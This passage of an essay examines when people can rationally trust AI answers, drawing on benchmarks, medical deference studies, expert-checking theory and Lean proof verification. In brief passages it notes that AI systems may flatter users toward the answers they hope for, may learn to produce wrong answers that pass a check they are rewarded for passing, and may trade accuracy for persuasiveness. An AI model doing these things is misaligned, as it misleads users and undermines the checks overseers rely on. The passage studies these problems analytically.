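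Henry, who picks out the one real barn among papier-mâché copies, differs from Smith because he actually sees a barn. In the parallel case with the student, the model learned this poet's birthday from several biographies but makes up the birthdays of most other minor poets, and she happens to ask about one it has right. Her answer depends on the facts, by way of the biographers, but almost any similar question would have misled her. Philosophers disagree about whether Henry knows that he sees a barn. Ernest Sosa grants him a basic kind of knowledge, because his belief is correct thanks to his good eyesight, and denies him only a more reflective kind. It is less clear that Sosa could grant the student the same, since most of the skill behind her correct belief belongs to the biographers and the model.

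Many philosophers explain both cases with a safety condition, versions of which Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. The test is to imagine slightly different situations in which the person uses the same method, and to ask whether the resulting belief would be true, even if it is a different belief. A theorem could not have been false, but someone who got it from a chatbot's lucky guess could easily have believed a false one instead.

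For a chatbot, the slight differences that matter include the software picking another token, or the user wording the question differently or asking about the next poet. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, measured something close to this. It gave 18 models 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, in families of four closely related tasks. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tasks right and at least one task right in every family, but they were consistently right in only 85.8% of families on average. The best of them was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). So in about one family in seven, a leading model gave both right and wrong answers to nearly the same question, and its right answers would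 not give a user safe beliefs. These figures may not carry over to factual questions, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

The safety condition does not specify how small the chance of error must be. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million does not seem to know that it will lose, although it almost certainly will. After she reads the winning number in a newspaper, she does seem to know, although newspapers misprint numbers more often than once in a million. One explanation is that a newspaper prints the wrong number only if something goes wrong, whereas a ticket can win without anything going wrong. On this explanation, chatbots compare badly with newspapers, because they choose tokens partly by chance and can pick an unlikely and false one without malfunctioning. A developer can remove that element of chance by always taking the most probable token, but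 a small change in the wording of the question might still lead to a different answer.

### Which answers to count

Whether Henry could easily have been wrong depends on where the fakes are. If they were all in the next county, most people would say he knows he is looking at a barn. Someone who judges an answer by the chatbot's record faces a similar difficulty, because she has to decide which other answers to include. Suppose users ask a chatbot 1,000 questions, most of them on common topics.

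| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 891 | 9 | 99% |
| Obscure | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 49 | 95.1% |

The overall accuracy of 95.1% fits neither kind of question. Obscure questions make up a tenth of the total but produce 40 of the 49 errors, so someone who relies on the overall figure when asking one will be far too confident. The figure also depends on who is asking. If a group of historians asks 500 questions of each kind, the same chatbot is right only 79.5% of the time.

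Narrower classes help up to a point. A model may answer obscure questions about poets more reliably than obscure questions about football clubs, and a tester could keep dividing until a class contained a single answer. That class would then be 100% reliable if the answer was true, even if the model had guessed. A useful class has to be wide enough to include the errors the same process could easily have produced. Kalai and colleagues' analysis suggests one sensible division, between facts that appear often in the training text and facts that appear once. This fits the proposal, discussed earlier, to classify outputs by how information reaches the system.

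Users cannot see how often a fact appears in the training text, but they can look for rough signs of it. *Large Language Epistemology* suggests that language models, like textbooks, are most reliable on facts that hold everywhere and least reliable where the answer depends on local context. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, provides some support. The charity put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several chatbots gave one nation's rule as if it applied to all four.

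Suppose the student has no sign that her question is obscure. An internalist can say that she can reasonably be about 95% confident, since that is the best figure she has. A reliabilist who counts only obscure questions will say that her belief is not justified, because the process that produced it is right 60% of the time on such questions. If the answer is true, both can agree that she could easily have been wrong.

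### How often current models are wrong

*AA-Omniscience*, a test from the AI benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Wrong answers lower the score but declining to answer does not, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%, as it would under Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. The best score was 4.8 when the test was new, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the largest share of questions correctly, at 67%.

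The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct, including those in which the model declined to answer. A blog post from June, *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported the lowest rate so far among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced some of the questions in October, so the earlier and later figures are not strictly comparable.

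A hallucination rate of 4.2% means that, of the questions a model did not get right, it answered 4.2% wrongly and declined the rest, not that 4.2% of its answers are false. Suppose two models each get 60 questions out of 100 right. With a rate of 4.2%, the first gives about 2 wrong answers, so 97% of its answers are true. With a rate of 86%, the second gives about 34 wrong answers, so only 64% are true. A low rate does not prove knowledge either, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Carbon did not get its rate that way, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) also ranks it first on the test as a whole.

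Voronoi reports that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases in tests by the European Broadcasting Union in 2025. In Full Fact's 2026 results, many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and a few contradicted their own earlier answers. A user who happened to get a true answer could easily have got a false one.

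In Illingworth's experience, invented references have almost stopped, and exaggeration is now the usual fault. For example, a summary of a real source may turn a correlation into a cause. He cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised, in which most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the originals. In one part of the study, AI summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalisations. Such errors are harder to notice than an invented paper, because the link works and the topic matches. Illingworth now opens the original source for every number he intends to repeat, which takes him about two minutes.

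### Confidence signals

A good confidence signal would let users tell the common questions from the obscure ones without knowing anything about the training text. A source is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true, and likewise for every other level. In the example of 1,000 questions, a chatbot that marked every answer "95% confident" would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the label would not help users decide which answers to check. Marking the common answers 99% and the obscure ones 60% would be just as well calibrated and much more useful.

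Declining to answer is a simple signal of the same kind. Suppose the chatbot declines 50 of the 100 obscure questions and would have got 35 of those wrong. It gets 45 of the other 50 right, so its reliability on obscure questions rises from 60% to 90%, and its overall reliability rises from 95.1% to 98.5%. However, users lose the 15 correct answers it would have given to the questions it declined.

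Evidence on how well models' confidence matches their accuracy is mixed. In OpenAI's 2023 results, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research that found larger models reasonably well calibrated on such questions, while *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Most users see no probabilities, only a paragraph that may include a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Asking the chatbot whether it is sure may not help, because whatever caused the first error can also affect the second answer.

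Gemini 4 Carbon's results are more encouraging. If it gets at least 45% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then about 95% or more of the answers it gives are true. On this test, the fact that it answers is a good sign that the answer is correct.

People also have to notice a signal and interpret it correctly. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. In the previous 30 days, 81% had come across false information from a chatbot. Almost 95% checked replies some of the time, but only 14 people always did. Those who checked mostly looked for more information online or read the sources the chatbot gave, and they rarely asked it for a confidence rating.

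Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The conversation was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot's reply was either right or wrong. Some replies came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Others had no such signal. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the reply was correct, and rated the chatbot again.

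People who saw a confidence signal rated correct replies 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.62. They also rated replies marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so the signal and the reply's correctness had similarly small effects on their judgement. Once participants learned whether the reply was correct, the type of signal no longer made a significant difference to their trust, while correctness made a very large one.

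This is partly reasonable, because a confidence signal is evidence about whether an answer is true, and someone who already knows that no longer needs the evidence. But the signal should still affect how far she trusts the chatbot next time, since a chatbot that signalled low confidence in a wrong answer deserves more trust than one that signalled high confidence. Warren and colleagues found a small effect in this direction. After people learned the truth, average trust fell by 0.57 points among those who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one.

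The experiment cannot show how people would use an accurate signal. The researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong replies, so the signals didn't indicate whether a reply was right. Nobody could discover this from one screenshot, but a person who used the same chatbot for months might learn whether its signals were worth following.

The reader would also have to know what the percentages meant. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the reply was correct, while others took it to be the share of the reply that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer. If a reply makes 20 claims, "85%" means on the first reading that all of them are probably true, and on the second that three are false. One interviewee suggested highlighting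 the doubtful parts of a reply. A single percentage would have been little help to a reader of the summary of Illingworth's paper, but highlighting "27%" would have shown her which claim to look up.

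## Deferring to a machine that is more accurate than its user

Some AI systems are now more accurate than the professionals who might consult them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* in October, of MAI-DxO, a program that simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the program was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

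Park Jung-min (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24 adds that the test used 304 hard cases and that physicians without references got only 22% right. Park also reports TechCrunch's criticism that specialists or teams normally handle such cases. The test was a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish how patients would fare. Even so, a general physician who disagrees with such a program has to decide how much weight to give her own opinion.

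### Whether a machine can be an epistemic authority

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, explains that an epistemic authority for someone must be substantially better placed than that person to get the truth in some domain. Someone who is right 80% of the time is therefore not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. An authority need not be an expert, so a grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without knowing much about them. Jäger also distinguishes being an authority from seeming to be one, since people can defer to a source that is no better placed than they are.

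Philosophers have usually assumed that an authority knows or understands more than the people who defer to it. If language models have no beliefs, they neither know nor understand anything. Rico Hauswald considers denying that the models are authorities, granting them beliefs, or changing the concept of authority, and he chooses the last. As Mizrahi (2025) quotes him in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, a user defers to a model when she takes its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough for her to believe what they suggest. The outputs must also be reliably related to the truth. Bell fairly objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age. Hauswald could exclude the tree by borrowing Jäger's condition that an authority is able and prepared to help people reach their goals, but "prepared" seems to reintroduce intentions.

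Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that accuracy alone does not make an AI system an expert, because expertise also requires understanding and intellectual abilities. They think a person who uses an accurate system skilfully can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. According to a summary by the Zurich institute IBME, *New Publication*, they allow AI systems alone only weak authority in certain contexts. On this view, a patient should defer to the physician and the program together. That advice seems best when the pair is at least as accurate as the program alone, which experiments have not always found.

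Mizrahi gives two arguments against treating language models as authorities. The first is that they are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for its truth. Hauswald's reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" A thermometer is reliable, though it has no regard for truth either. Mizrahi's second argument is that an authority must be able to take responsibility for its outputs and be accountable for them, a condition that some philosophers also place on assertion. But a physician whom nobody could sue or dismiss might still be right far more often than her patient. Mizrahi may have shown that language models do not deserve the respect people owe to experts, but someone deciding whether to believe a model needs to know how accurate it is.

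### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that an authority's belief should pre-empt a person's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than adding to them. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient does not have pneumonia, but a program diagnoses it from his X-ray. If she pre-empts her own reasons, she believes he has pneumonia only because of the program's diagnosis. She may still remember the signs that led her to think otherwise, but she no longer bases her belief on them.

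The main argument for pre-emption, which goes back to Joseph Raz, appeals to the authority's track record. Suppose the program is right about 90% of X-rays and the doctor about 70%. She will be right 90% of the time if she always follows the program, but only 80% if she keeps her own view in a random half of their disagreements. Raz concludes that she can match the authority's accuracy only if its judgement replaces hers altogether.

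Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Jäger reject pre-emption as a general rule. On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is one weighty reason among a person's other reasons. Lackey worries about people, such as white supremacists, whose communities have taught them to trust the wrong authorities. If their leaders' word replaces all their other reasons, they have nothing left to correct it with. Jäger answers that this is a problem only if seeming to be an authority is enough to be one, though he admits that in practice people often choose their authorities badly.

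Jäger's own objection is that authorities are not omniscient. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully worked out that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him that 5,500 feet was enough and that he should fly another way. The instructor then took off without explaining, and Bocheński followed him. Bocheński may have been wise to do so, but he could not tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons for his plan.

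Dormandy adds that a person's own reason and an authority's agreement can together support a belief more than the authority's word alone. Defenders of pre-emption reply that the authority has probably already considered that reason, so adding it would count it twice.

### What the user's opinion adds

The doctor and the program show what is right on each side. If their errors are independent, 100 X-rays divide up as follows.

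| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 63 | 27 |
| Program wrong | 7 | 3 |

The doctor and the program disagree about 34 X-rays, and the program is right about 27 of them, or 79%. They agree about the other 66, and they are right about 63 of those, or 95%. So with no other information, the doctor should always accept the program's answer, as Raz's argument recommends. But her confidence in it should be 95% when she had reached the same answer and 79% when she had not. If she discarded her own opinion, she would be 90% confident in both cases. The difference could affect whether she orders another test.

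These figures assume that the doctor's errors are independent of the program's. Suppose instead that both tend to miss faint shadows, so that they are both wrong about 8 X-rays rather than 3, while each is as accurate overall as before. They now agree about 76 X-rays and are right about 68 of them, or 89%. When they disagree, the program is right 22 times out of 24, or 92%. The doctor's agreement no longer gives her any extra reason to believe the program, which supports the worry about double counting.

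She should also form her opinion before she sees the program's. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advice sometimes matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour, which reinforced the mistake. The experimenters called this effect "false confirmation".

Agreement can be stronger evidence that an answer is correct when there are many possible answers. Two doctors who independently misdiagnose a rare disease will rarely choose the same wrong diagnosis. So even a physician who is right about only 36% of very hard cases can provide strong evidence for MAI-DxO's diagnosis by reaching it independently.

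### When to override the machine

The doctor's 70% is an average, and she may do much better on some X-rays. Suppose that on a fifth of them she notices a sign that makes her right 95% of the time, while the program remains 90% accurate. If she keeps her own view on those and follows the program on the rest, she will be right about 91% of all X-rays, slightly more than the program. If she is overconfident and is right about only 80% of that fifth, her overall accuracy will be 88%. Whether she should ever override the program on her own judgement therefore depends on how well she can tell when she is right.

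She has a stronger case when she has evidence that the program lacked. Suppose half of her patients with such symptoms have pneumonia, and the program is equally accurate with those who have it and those who don't. Its positive verdict then makes the odds of pneumonia 9 to 1. She finds an X-ray from two years ago that shows the same shadow and that the program did not receive. If an unchanged shadow is 30 times as likely without pneumonia as with it, the odds become 9 to 30, a probability of about 23%. She should now reject the verdict, although the program is still much better than she is at reading X-rays. If the program had received the old image, she could not simply count that evidence again.

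Constantin and Grundmann, who defend pre-emption, have an answer to such cases. They imagine an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson who looks on a clear evening and sees nothing. They accept that she may rely on her eyes, because the question no longer falls within the astronomer's authority once she has a method at least as good as his. Jäger points out the odd consequence that the astronomer would also lose his authority if she saw the comet.

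Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that three familiar objections to pre-emption are more serious for AI:

- An authority may have missed the user's reasons, but an AI system's good record can lead people to assume that it has considered everything.
- Pre-emption can trap people in a community with bad standards. AI systems that also select what people see can do this without their noticing, and they lack the hesitation and self-doubt that might give a human away.
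- People who pre-empt give up their own grounds for belief. If a system gives no reasons, a doctor who does this is left depending on a verdict that she does not understand.

The first two objections mainly concern how people would misuse pre-emption, and a defender could ask them to choose their authorities more carefully. The second also applies less to systems that decline to answer some questions or give reasons for their answers. The third is strong if the doctor wants to understand the illness, but if she only wants to know whether the patient has it, a more accurate verdict may be a better reason for her belief than the reasons she gave up.

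Lange recommends that users defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system. For example, the patient is a child and the tests covered only adults.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
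4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the old X-ray.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in ordinary cases it gives the same answer as pre-emption. A doctor who merely disagrees with the program meets none of the four conditions and should defer. Lange holds that the doctor should combine the program's verdict with her own reasons, so her confidence should presumably fall, but the four conditions do not specify by how much.

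The third condition also seems too narrow. Suppose three doctors, each right 70% of the time, independently reach the opposite answer to the program's. The chance that the program is right is then about 41%, although none of the doctors is nearly as reliable as it is. Lange could treat the three as one collective authority, but a user would still need to work out how much weight to give their agreement.

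Lange admits that few current AI systems easily meet the requirements for being an authority. Medical imaging programs with a narrow task and rigorous clinical testing come close.

### How doctors use AI advice

Experiments show that physicians sometimes reject good advice from machines and accept bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to medical cases, first without help and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted the model's correct advice 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong, and resisted its incorrect advice 64.6% of the time when they had been right.

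At those rates, the doctor with the X-ray program would be right about 85% of the time. She would correct about 17 of her 27 avoidable errors and keep between 4 and 5 of the 7 answers on which she alone was right. That is much better than working alone, but worse than always following the program.

Citations made physicians more willing to follow both correct and incorrect advice. When they judged that a citation supported the advice, they adopted 77% of correct recommendations, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted only 35% of incorrect ones, compared with 92% otherwise. A citation that seems to support a claim is some evidence for it, but these physicians gave up too many correct answers because of such citations.

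Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. The experimenters attached a deliberately wrong AI suggestion to 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. People may be just as vulnerable to bad human advice. In an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues, inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

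Studies that plant errors in a program's output measure how often doctors catch them, but not how often a good program will mislead doctors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. Of 5,264 readings with AI, 477 (9.1%) changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and accuracy fell in 32 (0.6%). A doctor who rarely overrides a program this good will do well even if she is bad at spotting its errors.

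Adding a doctor to an accurate system does not always improve it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In another, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and they did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also found that AI helped doctors, but doctors using AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. One reason may be that doctors reject too much good advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians with AI help corrected only 35.4% to 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses.

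These results are a reason not to assume that Ferrario, Facchini and Termine's hybrid will be a better authority than the machine alone. Ferrario and his colleagues could reply that a doctor who handles advice badly has not used the system skilfully, so no hybrid expert has formed.

Doctors sometimes override AI for good reasons. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), a physician rejected a recommendation to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a test had confirmed that the patient needed it. The nine primary care physicians in the study followed 50.5% of the relevant guidelines on their own and 70.0% after reviewing AI recommendations. Part of this gap may not reflect better judgement, because a model can list every test in the textbook without having to ration tests and appointments as doctors do.

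When a system is weak on a class of cases, its user may be no better at them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined a model whose advice on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, was good overall but worse in complex cases. Researchers analysed the responses of 228 physicians, each of whom decided on treatment in four to six complex cases, one of them without advice. Without advice, they chose an optimal treatment only 47.1% of the time. A doctor who learns that the model is weaker on a case therefore has reason to be less confident in its advice, but she may also need to be less confident in her own judgement.

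### Opaque systems and loss of skill

The philosopher Amber Ross uses the comparison between opaque AI systems and human experts to ask when people may defer to such a system in morally sensitive decisions. She starts from John Hardwig's conditions for deferring to a human expert, which are that laypeople have not done the expert's reasoning, cannot do it, and cannot assess the evidence behind it. As Ross's conditions appear in Bell, people may defer to an opaque system only if:

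1. Neither humans nor transparent models have performed the task on the scale at which the opaque system will perform it.
2. Transparent models cannot in practice perform the task.
3. Nobody can explain the opaque system satisfactorily in the time the task allows.

These three requirements are only a minimum. None of them concerns accuracy, so an unreliable system could meet them all and still not be worth believing. They work better as rules for institutions than for individuals. If a simple scoring table predicted sepsis as well as a neural network, a hospital would have good reason to use the table, because its doctors could see when the table did not fit a patient. But if a doctor has only the network's prediction, the fact that the hospital could have chosen the table does not make that prediction weaker evidence.

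Deference may also erode the skills that make a second opinion useful. Lange worries that specialists who keep deferring will lose the ability to challenge a system when it fails, though he offers no measurements of this. In the X-ray example, if the doctor's unaided accuracy fell from 70% to 50%, her opinion would be no better than a coin toss, and the program's answer would be 90% likely to be right whether or not she agreed with it.

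Lange thinks his account reduces the danger because experts have to stay alert for reasons to withhold deference. That may not be enough, since looking for exceptions gives a doctor little practice at ordinary diagnosis. A hospital could instead ask her to record her own diagnosis before she sees the program's. This would give her practice and help keep her errors independent of the program's. She might still benefit from its advice, because Everett and colleagues found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

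## Checking a source that knows more than the checker

A doctor can know that a program reads 90% of X-rays correctly only if someone has compared its answers with confirmed diagnoses. On many questions, a person who relies on an AI system can't make such a comparison herself, because she lacks the knowledge to judge its answers.

People have the same difficulty with human experts. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could neither gather nor assess all of that evidence himself. He concludes that it can be rational to believe an expert without having the expert's evidence, and that someone who insists on working everything out for himself will often be less rational. Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig mentions a physics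 paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice should do when two experts contradict each other. Suppose a couple who know nothing about structures want to take down a wall in their house. A structural engineer tells them that it holds up the floor above, but an AI system that has analysed their plans and photographs concludes that it doesn't.

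### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman thinks a novice can draw on the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

A non-expert who can follow an argument and knows that its premises are true no longer depends on whoever gave it, but non-experts usually can't do this. They may still notice that one side in a debate answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as an indirect sign of expertise, though a fallible one, because a polished speaker can give the same impression without being an expert.

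People checking a source can also ask whether other experts agree. Goldman points out that the number who agree proves little by itself. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own claim. Ten matching replies from one AI model add little for the same reason, and even different models may share errors.

The engineer's licence is a credential that shows the couple that people who understand structures have examined her. An AI system has test results instead, and could have a certificate of the kind Schmidt and Blatt propose. A licensing exam can be fairly short because human skills tend to go together, so someone who can calculate the load on a beam can normally read a floor plan. An AI system may do the calculation perfectly but misread the plan, so testers have to check each skill separately.

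The engineer's interests give the couple some reason to discount her warning, since she may earn a fee for designing a steel beam. The AI system earns nothing, but training that rewards agreeableness can bias it towards what users hope to hear, and the couple have probably mentioned that they want an open kitchen. They can test for this bias by starting a new conversation and posing as people who want to keep the wall, which would be hard to do with the engineer.

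Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that she can check some past answers without the expert's knowledge, because a claim that is beyond her at one time can be obvious to her at another. She can't follow the calculations an astronomer uses to predict an eclipse, for example, but she can see whether it happens. An AI system could build a similar record on whether walls are load-bearing, since builders find out what a wall was holding up when they open the ceiling. That record would cover only questions whose answers eventually become plain, and the system might do worse on the rest.

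Some philosophers think Goldman's project is hopeless. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with him that novices have very little chance of settling an expert dispute themselves, but doubts that they can reliably reach a better justified judgement by assessing the experts. That seems too pessimistic about AI systems, which people can test thousands of times, though it may be right about the couple, who have only two verdicts about a single wall.

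### Whether winning an argument is a sign of truth

Goldman's indirect sign is the weakest of the five for AI, because AI systems are now very good at arguing. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 Oxford-style debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of its debates and came sixth out of 21 on average score. In experiments from June 2026, newer systems were more persuasive than expert humans, including debate champions. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising donations to Save the Children.

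Winning a debate is evidence for a speaker's claim only if the speaker is more likely to win when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose two equally skilled debaters disagree, and the one who is right wins 70% of the time. A listener who started at even odds should then be 70% confident in the winner's side. Suppose instead that an AI system argues against an amateur, and wins 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. If it wins, the listener's confidence in its claim should rise only from 50% to about 53%.

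A more persuasive answer can even be less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. One likely reason is that the most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

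So if the AI system out-argues the engineer, the couple have mostly learned that it argues well. Its argument could still help them if it included a claim they could check, for example that the joists above the wall run parallel to it and do not rest on it. A builder can cut a small hole in the ceiling to see whether that is true.

### When checking is easier than finding

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose someone asks an AI system for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633. A person working by hand might try 23 prime numbers without success before reaching 89, but needs only one multiplication to confirm the system's answer of 89 and 97. With a number hundreds of digits long, the search can take longer than anyone could wait, while a computer still does the multiplication in a fraction of a second. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class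 of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way.

The person who multiplies 89 by 97 doesn't need to know anything about the system's reliability, honesty or interests. A good check can even make a terrible source useful. If a share *r* of a source's answers are right, and a check passes all the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the chance that an answer which passes is right is:

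r ÷ (r + (1 − r)f)

Suppose only 1% of a source's answers are right. If the check never passes a wrong answer, every answer that passes is right. If it passes 1 in 10,000 wrong answers, about 99% of the answers that pass are right, but if it passes 1 in 100, only about half are. So a poor source needs a very strict check. The share of wrong answers that pass can also rise over time, because a system rewarded for passing a check may learn to produce wrong answers that pass.

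Multiplication also checks only one kind of answer. If the system wrongly replied that 8,633 has no such factors, the user would have nothing to multiply. Mathematicians have other ways to prove that a number is prime, but many questions have no known shortcut for checking either answer.

### From the four-colour theorem to Lean

Following a proof is usually easier than finding one, so mathematicians have long been able to check the work of colleagues cleverer than themselves. Thomas Tymoczko worried in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had ended this kind of checking, because no human could survey it. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the ordinary way and then begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The other Martian mathematicians come to accept "Simon says" as sufficient reason to believe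 a theorem. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form.

Modern proof checkers partly address this worry. Appel and Haken wrote their program for one theorem, and readers had to trust it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a proof of the same theorem in Coq, a general proof checker that mathematicians use for other theorems too. Readers can now trust one simple, well-tested program instead of a new, complicated one for each theorem.

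Most mathematicians who use such software now use Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. Its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics. A small component called the kernel checks every proof, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that this is the part users have to trust.

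The kernel checks a proof in much the same way that other programming languages catch an attempt to multiply a number by a word. In Lean, each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof that P implies Q works like a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. If someone gives that function a proof of something slightly different from P, the types do not match and the kernel rejects the whole proof. The kernel checks every step this way. Whether the types match does not depend on how many times an AI system failed before it found the proof.

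### What people still have to check

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement means what they intend. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that, for natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

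This slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is worse. If the author had required n to be both greater than 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and a proof would take one line.

Checking a statement can itself be hard. The company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, because a random mistake in a long list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but the proof would not expose a mistake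 that makes the theorem easier.

People also need to know which axioms a proof uses, because every proof has to start from something. Most of Mathlib rests on three:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- From any collection known to have members, one may pick a member.
- When mathematicians group related objects together, as they group 1/2 with 2/4, Lean may treat the members of a group as equal.

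An author can add other axioms, and could even declare the theorem itself an axiom, which would make its proof trivial. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof so that unfinished work can still compile. A single command lists everything a theorem assumes, including any use of "sorry".

### Bugs in the checkers

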